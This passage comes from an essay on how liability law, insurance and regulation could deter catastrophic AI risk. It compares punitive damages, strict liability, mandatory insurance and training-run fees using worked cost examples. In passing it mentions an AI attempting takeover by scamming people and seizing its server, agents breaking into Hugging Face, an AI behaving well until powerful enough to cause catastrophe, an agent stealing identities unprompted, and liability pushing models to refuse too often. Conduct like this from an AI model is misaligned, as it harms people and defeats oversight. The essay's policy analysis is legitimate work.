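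Weil replies to critics that juries do not have to be precise. If they are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, a developer will still expect to pay about the right amount. He adds that a regulator must also estimate the risk, and must do so before the system has failed. A jury can learn from the failure, although Weil warns against relying on it too heavily, because N should reflect what a reasonable developer would have thought at the time.

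Precision matters even less under negligence. To make the developer buy the $40 million safeguard, the expected punitive damages only have to exceed $20 million, so juries could underestimate the $50 million by more than half without changing the outcome. If they overestimate it, a developer that knows the due-care standard can avoid the damages by meeting that standard. If the standard is uncertain, very high damages could lead to too much care, as in Grady's example of the dam. Juries would need to be accurate, however, under the rule Weil prefers, which would make developers pay however careful they had been.

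An alternative is to give juries less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a checklist of ways an AI system could kill everyone, with punitive damages that rise by a fixed formula for each item that applies to the case. Weil told AXRP that this formula seemed arbitrary and that juries would still have a lot of discretion because many of the items were matters of degree. But he would welcome a better formula based on quantities that juries could estimate more easily, and a legislature could write one into law.

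Whether a developer would gain by spending on lawyers instead of the safeguard depends on how much the lawyers can reduce punitive damages. If punitive damages are set at 2.5 times compensatory damages, skipping the safeguard costs $70 million, of which $50 million is punitive. If the developer spends $5 million on extra lawyers who halve the punitive damages, skipping still costs $50 million including their fees. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer buys the safeguard. Hiring the lawyers is better for the developer only if they eliminate more than 70 percent of the punitive damages, which is plausible if every award depends on disputed testimony about a one-in-10,000 risk but much less likely if a statute fixes the ratio.

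Trout would replace the damages with a mandatory government fee on each large training run, with the amount based on surveys of experts. The government could charge the fee without waiting for an injury, but somebody would still have to estimate the same small probabilities.

Weil's proposal has an advantage over existing law, whose recklessness requirement gives developers another reason not to investigate a danger. Weil would base N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so a developer could not escape the extra damages by avoiding an obvious test. In that case, though, plaintiffs would still lack the test results they needed to prove how large the risk was.

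### Catastrophes that give no warning

If no ordinary injury comes before a catastrophe, no court will have a case in which to award damages for the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes that if developers and their insurers are confident that such cases will be rare, they may keep taking too much risk. He sees no strong reason to expect this. He points out that for the rule to work, developers only have to expect that a near miss is likely, so in theory it could work without anyone ever paying.

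On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave the example of a failed takeover attempt in which an AI system scams people to gather resources, perhaps seizes control of its own server, and harms some people before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents did something comparable when they broke into Hugging Face. Under Weil's rule, Hugging Face could have sued over its modest losses and asked for a much larger sum for the catastrophic risk.

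Misuse is less likely to produce a plaintiff. If the police arrest someone who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack before the attack takes place, nobody has been injured, however close it came. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would also produce no plaintiff before then.

Weil also points out that most wrongful-death awards leave out the victim's own loss. A quick and painless human extinction would therefore cause no compensable harm, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would take this literally, but he would change wrongful-death law to remove the problem.

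### Working backwards from the cost of care

Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, offers a way to set damages without first putting a value on the harm. He was thinking of losses that money cannot make good, such as the death of a child. Parents cannot name a fair price for a child's life, but they decide every day how much to spend on making small risks smaller. Cooter would have courts identify a precaution that most people consider reasonable and solve Hand's formula for the loss:

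L = B / p

Here p is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to reduce the risk of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000, damages for a death should be $1 million.

For deaths, this would probably raise awards. Cooter cites a 1996 survey in which the median award was $927,125 in 28 motor vehicle cases won by plaintiffs claiming wrongful death, though he warns that the number of cases is small. He also cites Viscusi's estimate that people's responses to risk imply a value of $3 million to $9 million per life. If awards rose to that range, a developer whose ordinary harm consists mainly of deaths would have a much stronger reason to be careful, even if courts ignored catastrophes.

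Cooter did not design the method for catastrophes. He remarks that perhaps no amount of money is worth risking a war that destroys humanity, but that this risk does not lead to tort suits. Still, his formula is useful when one precaution prevents both ordinary and catastrophic harm.

Suppose the $40 million safeguard would prevent 200 ordinary injuries costing $100,000 each, for a total of $20 million. Dividing the safeguard's cost by 200 gives damages of $200,000 per injury. A developer that skipped the safeguard would then pay $40 million in damages, the same amount the safeguard would have cost. Slightly higher damages would make the safeguard worth buying, without the court having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

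The method is more powerful when the developer can choose how much to spend, as in the earlier example, where spending x left expected ordinary harm of 100/x and expected catastrophic harm of 2,400/x. A developer that paid only for ordinary harm ignored any standard above 20. Cooter's formula, properly applied, uses the cost and effect of the last bit of precaution. At the efficient standard of 50, the last dollar spent prevents 4 cents of ordinary harm, so damages should be 25 times the ordinary loss. The developer then minimises its spending plus expected damages, x + 2,500/x, by spending 50. If the court considers 20 reasonable instead, the last dollar prevents 25 cents of ordinary harm, so damages are four times the loss and the developer spends 20. Damages set this way make the court's standard the developer's cheapest choice, whatever that standard is.

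The court still has to know what is reasonable. For child safety, it can look to what careful parents do. AI developers have no comparable shared practice for catastrophic risk, and if they all spend too little on precautions, damages based on their spending will be too low. But a court could use a standard set by a legislature, or the precautions of the most careful company. Deciding whether a precaution is reasonable, which a negligence case requires anyway, is also easier than putting a figure on a one-in-10,000 risk.

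Courts might not accept the result as compensation. Money can cover a user's loss of $100,000 in medical bills, so a $200,000 award would look like $100,000 of compensation and $100,000 of punishment. That 1-to-1 ratio is probably low enough to be constitutional, though the plaintiff would have to prove recklessness under existing law. An award of 25 times the loss would face the same constitutional limit as Weil's proposal. Cooter's method removes the need to estimate the catastrophe, but when a safeguard prevents few ordinary injuries, the awards would still have to be larger than the Supreme Court is likely to allow.

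## Would strict liability, insurance or regulation do better?

Raising damages keeps the negligence rule and changes only what a careless developer pays. A legislature could instead impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This would give the developer no stronger reason to adopt the $40 million safeguard than negligence does.

A strictly liable developer that skips the safeguard pays $45 million a year in ordinary claims. If it buys the safeguard, it pays $40 million for the safeguard and $25 million for the injuries that still happen, a total of $65 million. Skipping the safeguard saves it $20 million, the same as under incremental liability.

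| Rule | Cost of skipping | Cost of buying | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, incremental liability | $20 million | $40 million | Skip |
| Negligence, full liability | $45 million | $40 million | Buy |
| Strict liability | $45 million | $65 million | Skip |

Negligence liability works better than strict liability here because a developer that takes due care avoids the $25 million in liability. Strict liability removes that reward. Strict liability also leads to too little care when the developer can choose how much to spend. The developer minimises x + 100/x, where x is its spending on care and 100/x is the damages it expects to pay, both in millions of dollars. It therefore spends $10 million, although $50 million is justified.

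Strict liability helps victims who cannot tell whether due care would have prevented their injuries, because they would have to prove only that the model injured them. The developer would then buy any safeguard costing less than $20 million, but it would still leave the $50 million of expected catastrophic harm out of its calculation.

Strict liability has a bigger effect on whether the developer releases the model at all. Under incremental liability, a developer that skips the safeguard will release the model if it is worth more than $20 million a year to the company. Strict liability raises that threshold to $45 million. Some models would therefore stay off the market because of their ordinary harm, which would also remove any catastrophic risk they carry. But a model that rarely hurts its users would be just as profitable to release as before, even if it carried catastrophic risk.

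### The decision to release a model

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that negligence law overlooks the decision to undertake a risky activity. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects that courts would likewise ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little people know about controlling it. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

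Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Courts excuse a driver who takes the scenic route because social norms accept that risk, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm for releasing dangerous AI. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. The companies instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

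Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine, though Weil may be right about what lawyers will argue in practice. The Raines, for example, do not include keeping ChatGPT off the market in their list of missing precautions.

Strict liability may deter catastrophic risk no better than negligence does if courts award damages only for ordinary injuries. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million a year and benefits nobody else. Each year it causes $45 million of ordinary harm and $90 million of expected catastrophic harm, so releasing it is unreasonable. If a court agrees, the developer owes the whole $45 million, because none of the injuries would have happened without the release. It would owe the same amount under strict liability. Under either rule the developer keeps $55 million a year, so it releases the model.

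Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause when they do not collect all the benefits. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Another is a developer deciding how freely a model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses the answer, the developer will make the model refuse too often. He also thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

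Weil answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, and that a technology as promising as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for its harms. Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would solve the problem, because a developer with a large general subsidy would still lose money by letting its model answer the question about doses. Subsidising particular answers would take more expertise than a government is likely to have.

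This objection is strong for ordinary harm. Suppose a model is worth $30 million to its developer and another $60 million to people who pay nothing for it, and it causes $45 million of ordinary harm that no reasonable care would prevent. Strict liability keeps it off the market, a net loss to society of $45 million. But if the model also carries more than $45 million of expected catastrophic harm, society is better off without it. Developers have too little reason to release a model when others get much of the benefit, but too much reason when they will not pay for a catastrophe, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

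Some versions of strict liability are narrower. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases such as one where a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent steals identities without being told to. The developer would be liable if the conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would not cover cases where someone deliberately uses a model to make a weapon.

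In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) would not treat every harm an AI product causes as a malfunction if the seller has adequately warned consumers about its inherent dangers. He wants to avoid a "perfection tax" that penalises safety measures. This may be sensible when a product mainly endangers its users, but warning users does not protect other people from dying in a pandemic.

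### Strict liability for catastrophes alone

Ramakrishnan also considers limiting strict liability to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts already apply strict liability to activities like blasting, but they have generally refused to apply it to people who merely sell dangerous things, and they hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common. He also thinks the line would be hard to draw, because even if the ability to attack a power grid counts as dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software does.

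A legislature can override the doctrine and draw the line by the harm instead. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states that does this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model causes any of the following:

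- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Every frontier developer that helped create the model would be liable for the whole harm, though one that paid could seek contributions from the others. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen. Businesses and people that only use the model would be exempt, and a developer could not use contracts to make them cover its losses. These rules would help when a small company with few assets adapts a wealthy developer's open model, because victims could sue the wealthy developer.

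The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. Removing that burden would strengthen the threat of ruin for some companies. Suppose a developer has $300 billion to lose, and victims of a catastrophe have an even chance of making it pay under negligence law. If the threat of ruin adds $15 million a year to the $20 million in ordinary claims, the total is $35 million, so the developer skips a $40 million safeguard. If the bill made payment certain, the threat would add $30 million instead, raising the total to $50 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard.

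But a developer with $131 billion would skip the safeguard even if it were certain to pay. The bill cannot make a company lose more than it owns, and it does not require anyone to carry insurance. Its civil penalties would add almost no deterrence because they are capped at $5 million per violation, except for harm to critical infrastructure, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying $5 million is an expected cost of only $500. Ramakrishnan would also object that strict liability gives a developer near insolvency less reason to be careful than negligence does.

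The bill might do more about ordinary harm than its title suggests. The 100 deaths that trigger strict liability can come from a single event or add up over twelve months across one developer's models. If a company's chatbots caused 99 suicides in a year, each family would still have to prove negligence or a defect. A 100th would make the company strictly liable for all of them. This gives the company a strong incentive to prevent suicides, but not to prevent the theft of a model that can help make weapons.

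Illinois legislators have considered reducing liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for such disasters if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that qualified would no longer face the threat of ruin. The company with $300 billion would again compare the $40 million safeguard with $20 million in ordinary claims, and would skip it.

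### What an insurer would charge

If developers had to insure against catastrophes, they would pay premiums every year, whether or not a catastrophe happened. If insurers charged less to developers who took better precautions, being careful would save a developer money long before any lawsuit.

The insurer, however, considers only what it might have to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The $40 million safeguard lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which reduces the expected payout on $2 billion of cover by $200,000 a year. A fair premium would fall by the same amount, far less than the $20 million needed to change a developer's decision.

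A premium therefore cannot reflect losses above the policy limit. If the developer had few assets of its own, the limit would have to exceed $200 billion before a fair discount on the premium made the safeguard worth buying. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds.

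Trout accepts that a limit on liability could weaken incentives but expects a high limit to have little effect, because beyond a certain amount of damage, companies probably won't take much more care. That may be true where the same precautions prevent both medium-sized and enormous disasters. If the safeguard also lowered the yearly chance of a $2 billion cyberattack by 2 percentage points, the fair premium would fall by another $40 million. But a developer with $131 billion would have to pay for such an attack itself, so it already has that incentive without insurance. Insurance adds the most incentive for companies that couldn't pay for a medium-sized disaster, while Trout's mandate mainly covers the richest ones.

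He has other reasons for including them. He thinks their founders tend to be overconfident, that they are racing for market share, and that each spends too little on safety research because its rivals would share the benefits. He prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers, like the one American nuclear operators formed. It could fund shared research and refuse to cover a member that ignored good practice. He would also forbid a developer to use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since the parent would be paying itself.

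Fear might also push premiums well above a fair price. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a 17 percent discount would be enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million without government pressure, and a mutual would return its surplus to the developers.

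The discount also depends on insurers being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout says they have priced cyber risk fairly well overall. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of the premiums they collected. He concedes that accurate totals are weak evidence that insurers charged each customer the right price. For AI, he thinks premiums may depend on rough measures such as the size of the business. Such premiums would discourage developers from growing but would not reward them for buying the safeguard.

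Strict liability would make insurance more expensive. Geistfeld (*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, 2026) points out that many accident victims already have health insurance, so a company's liability policy often duplicates cover that the victims have paid for. Consumers pay again through higher prices. Strict liability harms the consumers it should protect if the extra insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth to them.

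His argument is persuasive for the $25 million of ordinary harm that the safeguard would not prevent, because strict liability moves that loss to the developer without making anyone safer. It is weaker for catastrophes, because there is less existing insurance to duplicate. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

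### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe three layers of cover for American nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with anything beyond that. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The middle layer would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents.

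The compulsory fee on training runs that Trout proposed in 2024 would go further. Developers would buy insurance directly from the government, but the fee would act as a tax on risk. The government would not have to cap it at the amount an insurer or a developer could pay. If buying the $40 million safeguard cut the fee by $50 million, skipping it would cost a developer $70 million in fees and ordinary claims, and the deterrence gap would close.

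To set the fees, officials would ask experts how likely various disasters are and how they expect the other experts to answer. Trout would pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. Developers would take part because they know their own models best, but they would also have a reason to play down the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. The government could spend the money on safety research, with larger contributions to projects that several developers support.

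The government could not compensate anyone after human extinction, as Trout acknowledges. That does not spoil the incentive, because the developer pays beforehand.

The proposal's effectiveness would depend on what raises or lowers the fee. Trout criticises the nuclear programme for basing its fees on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. But he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If they answered only that question, a developer that bought the safeguard would pay the same fee as one that skipped it.

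State insurance against catastrophes could make matters worse. A company with $300 billion to lose may buy the safeguard because it fears ruin. If the state covered catastrophes and charged the same fee whether or not the company bought the safeguard, the company's only remaining reason to buy it would be the $20 million in ordinary claims. To preserve the incentive, officials would have to inspect each developer's precautions and adjust its fee to match, which is much of what a safety regulator does.

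### Paying for risk before anyone is hurt

Courts could also charge for risk without insurance. In the 1980s, the law professor Glen Robinson argued for liability based on creating a risk instead of causing an injury, and Landes and Posner considered a similar idea for catastrophic injuries. The usual example is a toxic chemical that causes cancer many years later. If exposure gives someone a 1 percent chance of a cancer that would do $1 million of harm, that person could collect $10,000 at once. The company responsible for the exposure would pay while still in business, and nobody would have to prove decades later which cancers the chemical had caused.

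In theory, liability for risk closes the deterrence gap exactly. A developer that skipped the $40 million safeguard would owe $50 million a year for the expected catastrophic harm. Most large developers could pay that, although none could pay $500 billion. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, which charge for the same risk, liability for risk doesn't require an injured plaintiff, so it could also cover a planned attack that the police stop in time.

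Finding a plaintiff would be difficult. Workers exposed to a chemical are a fairly small group, and doctors may have good figures for their risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill almost anyone. If 340 million Americans shared the $50 million equally, each would have a claim for about 15 cents a year. Even if courts allowed claims without an injury, only a class action or an attorney general could realistically collect the money. A regulator could more simply fine the developer for the missing safeguard.

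### When regulation works better

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with safety rules that apply before an accident. He argues that the better choice depends on whether companies know more about their risks than regulators do, whether they can pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

For catastrophic AI risk, the clearest reason to regulate is that developers couldn't pay the damages. No developer has $500 billion to pay, but a rule requiring the safeguard would apply regardless of a company's assets. A developer might also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace an attack to its model, or because the courts have stopped working. A regulator can check for the safeguard before an attack happens.

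Liability often costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must supervise every company, including careful ones. But there are only a few frontier developers, so supervising them should be affordable. The safeguard is worth $30 million a year more than it costs, so a regulator that cost $10 million a year for each developer would be worth having if it ensured that every developer bought the safeguard.

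The best argument for liability is that developers know more than regulators about how to make AI safe, and Weil relies on it heavily. People disagree so much about AI that a regulator might impose useless rules or none, whereas liability leaves companies to find the best precautions. He says that liability also adjusts to the risk as real injuries reveal it. That is a good reason to use it for bad medical advice, but small injuries will not reveal the chance of an engineered pandemic. A developer's better knowledge helps only if the developer will have to pay for the harm it can foresee, and the damages it can expect to pay here leave out nearly all of that harm.

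Using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, according to Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which assumes that regulators know too little about risk and that companies may escape suits or be unable to pay. A regulator could require the $40 million safeguard because liability will not lead the developer to buy it. Liability would still give the developer a reason to buy a $5 million filter that regulators don't know about if the filter prevented $8 million of ordinary claims.

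Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that clear liability and compulsory insurance can pay for research into risks and safer designs, which make it easier to regulate well. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but also thinks regulation is urgent, because fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating dangers. He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to make companies investigate.

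### What the law requires before a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act mainly require disclosure. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to the state. But the developer decides what goes into the plan, and neither law sets the level of safety the plan must achieve.

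A developer that never promised the $40 million safeguard can therefore skip it without breaking either law. If its published plan includes the safeguard, skipping it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York's amended law sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the safeguard saves the developer $20 million a year after it pays ordinary claims. At the maximum penalties, it would take 20 violations a year to cancel that saving in California and eight in New York, where the penalties would total $22 million.

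If a state counted a missing safeguard as one continuing violation, the penalty would be far too small to deter developers. Larger penalties alone would not fix this, because they would give developers a reason to promise less in their safety plans. The plans may be more useful in negligence cases, where a plaintiff could cite a developer's own broken promise as evidence of carelessness, or a competitor's plan to show that a precaution was practical.

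Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would go much further. He wants legislation that makes frontier developers assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside testers could find dangers that a developer has a financial reason not to look for, and they could act without waiting for an injured plaintiff.

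If the government could stop training, a developer could easily lose more from a delay than it saves by skipping a safeguard. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a three-day delay would cost the developer $30 million, more than the $20 million it saves in a year without the safeguard. The government would still have to decide which safeguards are worth requiring, and it might demand one that costs $80 million and prevents only $70 million of harm. Trout notes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the industry, so officials would depend on evaluators who do not work for the developers but understand the models as well as they do.
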